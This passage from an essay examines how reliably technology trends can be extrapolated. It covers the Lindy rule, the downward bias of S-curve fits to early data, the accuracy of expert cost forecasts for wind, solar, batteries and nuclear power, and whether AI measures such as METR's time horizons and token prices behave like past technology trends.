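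All of these versions assume that the older a trend is, the less likely it is to stop in any given year. *the lindy effect* (2012), a blog post, contrasts this with people, who are more likely to die in the next year when old than when young, and radioactive atoms, which are equally likely to decay at any age. With an exponent of 1, a trend's yearly risk of stopping is about one in seven when it is seven years old and one in thirty when it is thirty. If trends instead behaved like atoms, and stopped at the 4% a year that AI Impacts' examples suggest, the chance of a trend ending within two years would be about 8%.

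The main objection to Alexander's 22% is that nobody has shown that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution. People usually apply the rule to things such as books, which can stay in print indefinitely. Exponential growth has to end, so another year of it could mean that the end is closer. The argument also depends on people looking at a trend at a random moment, but they are more likely to start asking about it once it has become spectacular. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

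One example can't test the Lindy rule, which forecasts that a thing's total lifespan will be twice its current age. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, applies the rule to the wheeled huts from which people used to bathe in the sea. They lasted about 185 years, from 1735 to the early 1920s. The post counts a forecast as correct if it is within 25% of the true lifespan, and finds that the rule was correct only from 1805 to 1851, about a quarter of the time. Any lifespan would give exactly a quarter, because doubling an age gives an answer within 25% of the lifespan only while the age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of it.

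A proper test of the rule would take many trends and check how many of those that reached a given age went on to double it. The start and end dates in AI Impacts' collection allow a rough version of this test. Of the periods of progress that ended in a plateau, 16 lasted at least seven years. The rule predicts that eight of these would reach 14 years, and nine did. It also predicts that three or four would end before their ninth year, and two did. The match is fairly close, but 16 cases are too few to distinguish the rule from its alternatives, and AI Impacts included these trends because they stopped. Several of them also probably started before their records did.

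### Why early data don't show the ceiling

Unlike the Lindy rule, an S-curve's formula includes a ceiling, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because a logistic curve barely slows at first. If its early growth rate is 30% a year, it still grows at 29.7% when the quantity is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 29.4% when the quantity has doubled to 2%. To estimate the ceiling from this period, a forecaster has to detect that difference of 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary noise in the data hides.

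With perfect data, three points are enough to determine a logistic curve. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, explains in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* why this doesn't help much. Real processes need not follow the logistic formula. The general equation for growth that slows is

dx/dt = r · H(x) · x

where H(x) is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve it falls in a straight line from the beginning. But it could also stay at 1 until x reaches half the ceiling and only then start to fall. Growth would be exactly exponential up to that point, and even unlimited perfect data from before it would fit a ceiling of ten times the current level as well as one of a thousand times.

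This can easily happen when the causes of early growth differ from the causes of the slowdown. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, early sales contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) give another example in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They simulated an epidemic in a population divided into groups of 10% and 90%, and ran two versions with different immunity and incubation periods for the groups. The two infection curves were the same for 18 days and then moved far apart.

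Forecasters have made this mistake with real data. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, although shale drilling later took it past that level. World production kept rising, while a growing number of papers predicted that it would soon peak. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many cases as predicted.

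They find that the errors tend to go in the same direction. An S-curve fitted to early data usually puts the midpoint close to the present. The midpoint of a logistic curve is at half the ceiling, so the fit also puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. In one of their simulations, the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived, so a forecaster who refitted the curve every year until then would have predicted each time that growth was about to slow.

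*Sigmoids behaving badly* offers modest remedies. Forecasters can treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless they have reason to think that the damping sets in early and strongly. Outside knowledge about what limits the growth helps more. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and if each patient infects three others at first, in the simplest model it starts to die out once two-thirds of the population has had the disease. One rule of thumb is that forecasts become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell when that has happened.

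Knowing the growth rate also helps, at least in theory. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the first half of a curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The setup favored accurate estimates, however, because they had assumed beforehand that any ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely, and the true ceiling is in the middle of that range.

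### Correcting the bias in S-curve fits

Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias more precisely in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*. He simulated logistic curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted an S-curve to the first part of each, 10,000 times for every stage of growth. When the curve had reached 5% of its ceiling, the typical estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value. The estimated midpoint was about three years too early, on a curve whose true midpoint was ten years away. The bias lasted until the curve had reached 30–40% of its ceiling. The estimated growth rate was about right at every stage.

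These fits were less pessimistic than those that worried Sandberg and colleagues. When a curve has reached 5% of its true ceiling, an estimate of 40% of that ceiling is still eight times the current level. Another common fitting method had a smaller typical error, but its estimates varied far more, with the middle half ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and the noise being easier to estimate than the ceiling. It works in four steps:

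1. Fit an S-curve to the real data and keep its estimates of the growth rate and the noise.
2. Simulate many curves with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling, fit each one at different stages, and record how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage.
3. Find the stage that matches the real data by comparing how far away the fitted midpoint appears to be.
4. Divide the original estimate of the ceiling by the typical shortfall at that stage.

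For example, if the fit gives a ceiling of 400 and fits at that stage typically give 40% of the true ceiling, the corrected estimate is 1,000. In simulations of trends at 5% of their ceiling, the typical corrected estimate was about right, and half of the estimates were between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value.

The correction works well on simulated data partly because Wagenvoort knew what kind of curve and noise he had put in. If the real damping starts late, as in Armstrong's example, the simulated curves have the wrong shape and the correction will be wrong. It also becomes less reliable when data are as noisy as the solar capacity figures, whose estimated noise was about five times that in his main simulations. For electric cars, he had only 15 years of data. He applied the correction to both and found that solar capacity could reach about 9,000 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024,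 but he presents this as a demonstration of the method and not as a definitive forecast.

Another part of the thesis, written with Lafond, Farmer and Joel Dyer, bases the shape of the curve on history instead. They collected 120 records of how technologies spread and found that growth typically slows down differently from how it sped up, so the symmetrical logistic curve is usually the wrong one. Using these records, they forecast that solar panels will generate about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2050. Even with 120 records, the 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a 36-fold difference.

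That range may still be too narrow for a technology picked at random. The collection includes only records that cover a complete S-curve, and the researchers cut off the years in which a technology was dying out. Their method can therefore estimate where a technology will level off if it follows the usual course, but the collection contains no technologies that stalled before completing an S-curve.

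## Do forecasters usually underestimate technology?

People who cite solar power are often arguing that experts underestimate technology in general. Databases of cost and performance can't test this claim, because they record how technologies turned out, not what anyone expected. Testing it requires forecasts written down in advance and a rule for scoring them.

The question needs a more precise definition, because lists of famous forecasting mistakes tend to mix three kinds of error. Forecasters may misjudge cost or performance, as when a product turns out much cheaper than they expected. They may misjudge deployment, which is how much of a technology people install or buy, as the International Energy Agency did in its solar projections. Or they may misjudge arrival, expecting an invention decades too early or too late, or one that never comes. A forecaster can be badly wrong about one of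 these and right about the others.

### Costs of wind, batteries and nuclear power

Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues tested forecasts of energy technology costs against actual costs in 2019 in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They used six technologies for which they had both observed costs and expert elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of likely values. They also made hindcasts with Moore's law and Wright's law from various past dates. All the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

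According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre linked to the work, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Six coin tosses produce five or more heads 11% of the time, so chance alone could produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause of the underestimates was change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces, which would have made several technologies cheaper at once. The six results therefore weren't independent, and they are weaker evidence than six separate cases would be.

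The models did better than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges, which should contain the true cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. But the models only extended past rates of improvement, and their forecasts were usually too high as well. Costs must therefore have fallen faster in those years than they had before, so an expert who trusted the trend would also have underestimated these technologies.

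Experts also underestimated how quickly the cost of wind power would fall. In *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists, who expected the cost of wind electricity to fall by 24–30% by 2030. The specialists also gave a low-cost case, with what they thought was only a 10% chance that costs would be even lower. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) checked these forecasts against later costs in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs fell by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%, both far more than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case.

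Wiser and colleagues had worried that people who work in wind power might be too optimistic about it, but the experts turned out to be too pessimistic. Cheaper loans and steel explain only a little of the gap between forecast and outcome. The researchers suspect that the experts underestimated how much competitive auctions would push down prices. Turbines also grew faster than expected, and by 2019 their capacity had already grown by nearly half the amount forecast for 2030. The researchers acknowledge that five years is a short time to judge a forecast for 2030.

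Extrapolating past trends would have done no better than the experts for wind. Onshore costs fell by 35–46% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so a learning curve (Wright's law) based on the long-term rate would have missed by about as much as the experts did. For offshore wind, some studies had found large cost increases from 2000 to 2014, and a curve fitted to that history would probably have projected further increases. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to fall, but they were wrong about how much.

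Forecasters may have underestimated batteries even more. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. A learning curve in which costs fall 28% with each doubling of production fits the past closely. The article uses it to project a price of $27 in 2050, which can't be checked until then.

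Forecasts may be inaccurate partly because of what researchers ask experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that experts do poorly when asked directly for future costs, especially for very new technologies. It recommends that researchers instead ask experts to rate how complex a design is and how much each unit needs customising, then look up how fast the costs of similar designs have fallen. The method's cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrating solar power. This is encouraging, but the check was done after the fact, on three technologies whose history the experts may already have known.

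Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power in the United States, overestimating the technology for decades. Farmer and Lafond, citing Cooper, describe forecasts of its cost as too low by about a factor of three. That error was much bigger than the one for wind. Even if the wind experts had expected no fall in cost, a 36% fall would have left their forecast too high by a factor of only about 1.6, although errors have less time to grow in five years.

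Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, found that within a single decade forecasters overestimated how far nuclear costs would fall and underestimated how far offshore wind costs would fall. The researchers chose these two technologies to illustrate how the usual methods can fail, so the pair doesn't show which error is more common. They attribute the errors to methods that leave out much of how innovation works, such as whether a technology has a market and whether institutions support it.

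Forecasters also have a lot of freedom in choosing which published estimate to use. Twelve studies of onshore wind estimated how costs change when cumulative production doubles, and their results ranged from a 32% fall to an 11% rise. After three doublings, the cost would be 31% of its starting value at the first rate and 137% at the second. Two careful forecasters could pick different published rates and make errors in opposite directions.

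### Deployment, and how it gets counted twice

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) reports that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated how much it would cost. The first error can cause the second. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how solar costs respond to production, with the exponent of −0.38 that Lafond and colleagues estimated, but expects only a quarter of the cumulative production that actually happens. If production really drives cost, the cost forecast will be too high by a factor of 4^0.38, or about 1.7. Counting the deployment and cost errors as separate failures would then count one mistake twice. The cost error can also cause the deployment error, since a model that overestimates the cost of solar panels will usually project fewer installations.

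Deployment projections are hard to score fairly because many aren't predictions. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) explains that these projections often describe the best path a model can find under particular economic, technical and policy conditions. If governments adopt different policies, the projection is wrong even if the modeller judged the technology correctly. The article adds that even modellers who try to be realistic often fail to predict what happens.

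Real forecasts of deployment have a reason to come out low, because Wagenvoort found that S-curves fitted to early data are biased downward. But his own forecasts differ from those of energy modellers in both directions. His median for solar power in 2050 is above nearly all the scenarios collected for the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, while his median for wind, about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, is below many of them. If he is right, which won't be known until mid-century, energy modellers are too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about wind.

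### Inventions that came late or never

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate them. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were judged correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field.

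The list included automated grocery stores. Amazon opened its first checkout-free shop to the public in January 2018, 18 years after the deadline, and even that shop had staff. The list also included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light the night, and nobody has built either.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used forecasts that gave a year for a particular event. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30% of its horizon, the time between making the forecast and the year it named. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. The automated grocery store forecast fails by this rule, because its 33-year horizon allows a delay of about ten years.

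About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further, even though the rule allows more room for error at long horizons. Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of forecasts, and only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. They also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it, which is the result most relevant to whether experts underestimate technology.

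Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think tank report, a book on the future of warfare, the findings of a US Army project, and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only those in fields they knew. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a working system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

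Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring. If a weapon forecast in 1996 to exist by 2020 had appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as a complete success. Under the 30% rule it would have failed, because the weapon appeared about eight years before the window opened. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, and their paper came out two years before the target date, so a few technologies may have arrived after the scoring. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, and they argue that long-term forecasts are useful for managing the kind of research it funds.

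Their rule also detects almost no underestimates. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 fails only if the technology doesn't arrive by then, so an early arrival counts as a success. Only two of the statements about weapons aimed at visible targets predicted that a technology would be absent. The book's author expected no laser weapons and no electromagnetic guns on ground or air vehicles. The novel put both on aircraft, so the scorers could not have rated both authors entirely right. Disagreements like these may partly explain why this category had the lowest average, at 0.50.

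The scoring rules in these collections determine which errors they can show:

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a success | What a miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel rates the forecast good and timely | Nearly always that the forecaster expected too much |
| Fye and colleagues | Events with a forecast year | The event happens within 30% of the horizon | An error in either direction |
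| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | A working system exists by 2020 | Nearly always that the forecaster expected too much |
| Meng and colleagues | Costs of six energy technologies in 2019 | The actual cost is inside the forecast range | An error in either direction |

Kott and Perconti did not try to count technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, and they call this omission perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. Failing to imagine a technology at all is the most complete way to underestimate it, but in those cases there is no forecast to score.

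Some forecasters have recorded what they did not expect as well as what they did. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise in which forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. In 2011 assessors found 13 of the 18 predictions correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but five errors are too few to establish a tendency to overestimate or underestimate change.

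### Which forecasts get a score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser looked for systematic evaluations of forecasts at least ten years ahead. He found only a few, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, and thought they all shared many of the same limitations. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasts. Many are too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones can be hard to find.

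Scorers keep only the forecasts they can check. Kott and Perconti discarded vague statements such as "growing role of information". They also left out a 1992 report by Krepinevich, which they considered insightful and prescient, because it gave no date. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might be available if research went well, they rewrote this as a claim that it would be available. Leaving out the Krepinevich report may have lowered the measured accuracy, and the rewriting made hedged forecasts easier to get wrong. It isn't possible to tell how much the discarded vague forecasts would have changed the result, or in which direction.

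Fame affects which old forecasts people look up. Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 got enthusiastic press coverage when that year arrived, but Kott and Perconti know of no quantitative assessment of them. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, which Albright had a panel of experts score 35 years later, came from a famous book. Coefficient Giving quotes a biographer of Kahn who called the book "the single most important work in the field" of futurology. A duller list from the same year would probably not have attracted such a panel, whether or not most of its predictions were right.

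The choice of horizon also matters. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers. The scored cost forecasts for energy cover ten years or less, while the lists of inventions cover 20 to 33 years, so any apparent difference between cost forecasts and invention forecasts could be partly due to their horizons.

Repetition makes thin evidence look thick. An agency that publishes a projection every year and keeps the same method will tend to repeat the same mistake, and ten editions that are all too low are much closer to one case than to ten. Surveys have the same problem, because experts read the same reports and talk to each other. Suppose that n forecasts have errors of similar size and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average then carries as much information as

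n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 1,100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, it would be about ten. The truck forecasts in particular are all about one event, the fall in battery prices, and the 163 wind specialists were all surprised by the same fall in wind costs. A critic who counts forecasters would have well over a thousand examples of experts underestimating technology, and a critic who counts technologies would have two.

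Whole fields may also be missing from the evidence on forecast accuracy. *Past speculations of the future* (2016) reviewed how people forecast new health technologies and found that consulting experts was the main method and often the only one. The review had not yet considered whether the experts were right.

### Where forecasters did underestimate

The evidence of underestimation is strongest for the fall in solar, wind and battery costs, and for the deployment of solar power, from about 2010 onwards. Several forecasting methods made this error, and it may be continuing. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. But these cases come from one sector in one period, when governments were deliberately building up these industries. It would be reasonable to expect a similar error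 in another sector with similar government support, but not to conclude that experts on bridges or medicines are too pessimistic. Experts on nuclear power were too optimistic for decades.

Forecasters in the collections were more accurate about computing than about other fields, even though computing is where people most often assume that experts underestimate progress. Albright's 80% is one example, and Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, although they could not explain why from their data. In Kott and Perconti's data, statements about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87 for accuracy, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since 36 of the 38 statements in the first group were at least half true, against 30 of the 43 in the second.

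Albright suggests that the trends towards cheaper and more capable computing were already visible in 1967, and that forecasters could rely on them because each improvement made further innovation cheaper. This is plausible, and it would mean that extrapolation worked well in computing for a long time. But we can't tell from a list of computing inventions that arrived as expected how many others arrived unexpectedly. If forecasters missed many of those, they could have been right about most of what they predicted and still have badly underestimated computing.

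Forecasts of inventions outside computing have leaned towards expecting too much. At least half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in those fields failed, though their list could hardly have revealed underestimates. Fye and colleagues collected forecasts with specific dates, which could reveal errors in both directions, and found overestimates and underestimates about equally common. This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that forecasters have no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate technology.

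There is better evidence that experts are too sure of themselves. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with the true value too frequently outside the experts' range. Meng and colleagues found that expert surveys generally produce narrower ranges than models do, and that for wind power, experts who allowed for more uncertainty were more accurate. Someone given an expert forecast about an unfamiliar technology therefore has good reason to widen its range, but little reason to assume that the technology will do better than the expert expects.

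## Do AI's own trends belong in the same reference class?

AI's records mostly differ in kind from those of past technologies, though forecasters who take error ranges from those technologies assume they are alike. The cost databases hold yearly unit costs, usually over 10 to 40 years, for a unit whose meaning stays the same. AI's records are mostly test scores over a few years. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no AI measure works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. For example, Lewis thinks any success on a test of making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and a higher success rate only a bonus. We can usually tell from scores which of two models is better, but not by how much, and any claim about the speed of progress depends on the size of the difference.

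The inputs differ too. Production of the goods in the databases mostly grew at a steady rate, while spending on AI and the computing power behind it have been rising very fast. If a capability measure rises with inputs raised to the power a, and inputs grow at a rate g, the measure grows at a × g. Someone who extends the capability trend therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that inputs will keep growing at g. If input growth halves, the measure's growth rate also halves, even though the technology responds to investment as before. The databases offer little evidence about such slowdowns because they contain so few products whose production stalled.

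### The price of a fixed level of capability

One AI series does resemble those in the databases. It is the price over time of running the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score on a test, usually given per million tokens (fragments of words). In November 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in AI companies, estimated that this price falls tenfold a year. Its example was a score for which the price fell from $60 per million tokens in 2021 to $0.06 three years later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in March 2025 that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Both estimates predate the models of 2026.

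The two estimates differ greatly, but both are far outside the range of the databases. A ninefold fall in price is a drop of 89% a year, while the price of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology on Farmer and Lafond's list, fell by 57% a year. A forecaster who accounts for regression to the mean should expect such rates to slow, especially as they come from only a few years of prices, too short a record to have been included in Farmer and Lafond's study.

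These series are also selected on the outcome. Nobody can draw a price trend for a score until a cheaper model reaches it, so the averages leave out every capability that only one expensive model has. The figures are prices, not costs, so a company that cuts its price to win customers makes the technology look as if it had improved.

### The Wharton forecast of a plateau

METR's time horizon goes back further, to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. For each model they estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's horizon is h, its chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human time t is

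1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h the chance is 50%. With β = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR then plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and the points lay close to a straight line, with a doubling time of about seven months.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026), the Wharton paper to which Scott Alexander gave his first prize, challenged that line. It used METR's data on 15 leading models, the last released in November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data bent only far in the future, but Ge and colleagues fitted one and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

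A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after that date and has a horizon of about 3.6 hours on METR's later set of tasks, so the S-curve implied a ceiling of seven hours at most. (The older data that Ge and colleagues used gave GPT-5 a lower figure, which would make the ceiling lower still.)

They also proposed a model with two parts. One is the base ability that a language model gets from its size and training data. The other is reasoning, meaning the gain from training a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. The two multiply:

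h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b and r are S-curves, and r counts only for models that use reasoning. The fitted midpoint was November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This version gave nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

The underlying argument is reasonable. Improvements in separate technologies can follow one another closely enough to look like a single exponential, and growth ends when no new technology arrives. Ge and colleagues proved a simplified version for several S-curves of equal steepness with evenly spaced midpoints. In that version the growth rate can only fall, because each component stops contributing as it nears its ceiling. But METR's horizons grew faster after 2023. The fitted model can reproduce this by switching reasoning on, which amounts to adding a new technology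 at the point where the fit requires one.

The paper compared the fits by their average squared error. METR records horizons in minutes, so the square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Average squared error | Square root (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.4 | 5 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 203.7 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 511.8 | 23 |
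| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 |

The S-curve's lead is weaker evidence than it seems. Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, which is also how the table scores it, while METR minimised errors in logarithms. Scoring in minutes also makes the early models almost irrelevant. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve that gave it a full minute would be wrong by a factor of thirty but add almost nothing to the total error. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined where the curve bent. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, and said they were not offering a rigorous forecast.

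Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month. METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours and later lowered this to about 12, well above the S-curve's ceiling. METR's exponential trend was also too low, and did better than the S-curve only in that it was still rising. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours and doubling every seven months, it gave a horizon of about 6.5 hours by then.

The two-part model did not diverge from METR's line until July 2026, when the same arithmetic would have put METR's line at 10 or 11 hours. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons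 are doubling every 3.6 months. The levelling-off had not appeared in this measure by then.

This episode is easy to overstate. Ge and colleagues' S-curve had the usual bias of fits to early data, and a forecaster who knew about that bias could have discounted the paper when it came out. Their broader claim, that the data alone can't rule out either curve, is still correct. But the episode does add a case about AI itself, in which the forecasters wrote down the dates before the outcome was known.

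### How far the time-horizon chart can be trusted

METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found that it was close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

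They checked their version by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting it on four and predicting the fifth. It beat a version of METR's method on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall inside the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the chart may track ability quite well even where "length of task" is a misleading name for what it measures.

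This matters for extrapolation because the tasks stop at about 30 hours of human work, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in the same way for tasks that take a month or a year. If difficulty rises little with length in that range, a small improvement in models will lengthen horizons sharply, but if it rises steeply, horizons will stall even as models keep improving. A cost series doesn't have this problem, because an inflation-adjusted dollar is the same unit in the forecast year as it is today.

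The human times are uncertain. METR usually had about four people attempt each task and averaged the successful times, but for 29% of the tasks it relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when people's failed attempts were counted. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

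METR has been running out of tasks that are hard enough. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" and said the method needed longer tasks. By May, the notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. The November update adds much longer tasks, so its figure of a working week comes from a newer and less tested part of the scale.

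### Which AI measures people watch

METR's graph became famous because it rose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly posting screenshots of it, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. A measure on which AI had barely improved since 2019 would not have become as famous. METR tried the same method on video understanding and found only a weak link between the time a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian mention this result, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

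Anyone who extends the famous chart should therefore expect some regression to the mean, as one forecaster did. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and couldn't keep doing so once it made up a large part of the total. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

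Researchers also retire a test when scores approach 100% and replace it with a harder one, on which scores start low and rise. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast future models' scores on ordinary tests, because tests hard enough to challenge those models don't exist yet. If the field always watches ten tests and replaces each after three years, scores on all ten will be rising at any moment, whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up or slowing down. METR's chart partly avoids this problem by putting all models on one scale, but it does so by adding harder tasks of the same general kind.

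Using tests that a machine can mark is itself a form of selection. Ramez Naam, who has written for years about the falling cost of solar power, argues that such tests favour clear-cut tasks over the mess of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that models inside Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and models inside OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and an expert on the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

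The same company's data give a different picture of long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the tasks are treated as three and six hours long, METR's formula with β = 1 gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March for both sets of tasks, and in October 2.6 hours for the shorter tasks and 3.2 for the longer ones. The horizon therefore doubled every four or five months, close to METR's pace but from a much lower level. The calculation is rough and depends on β, but it suggests that the horizon is much shorter on real work than on tests and not necessarily growing more slowly, at least at the 50% level.

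Data from real work have their own selection problem, which biases them in the opposite direction. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If people give harder work to a better assistant, its success rate will rise less than its ability.

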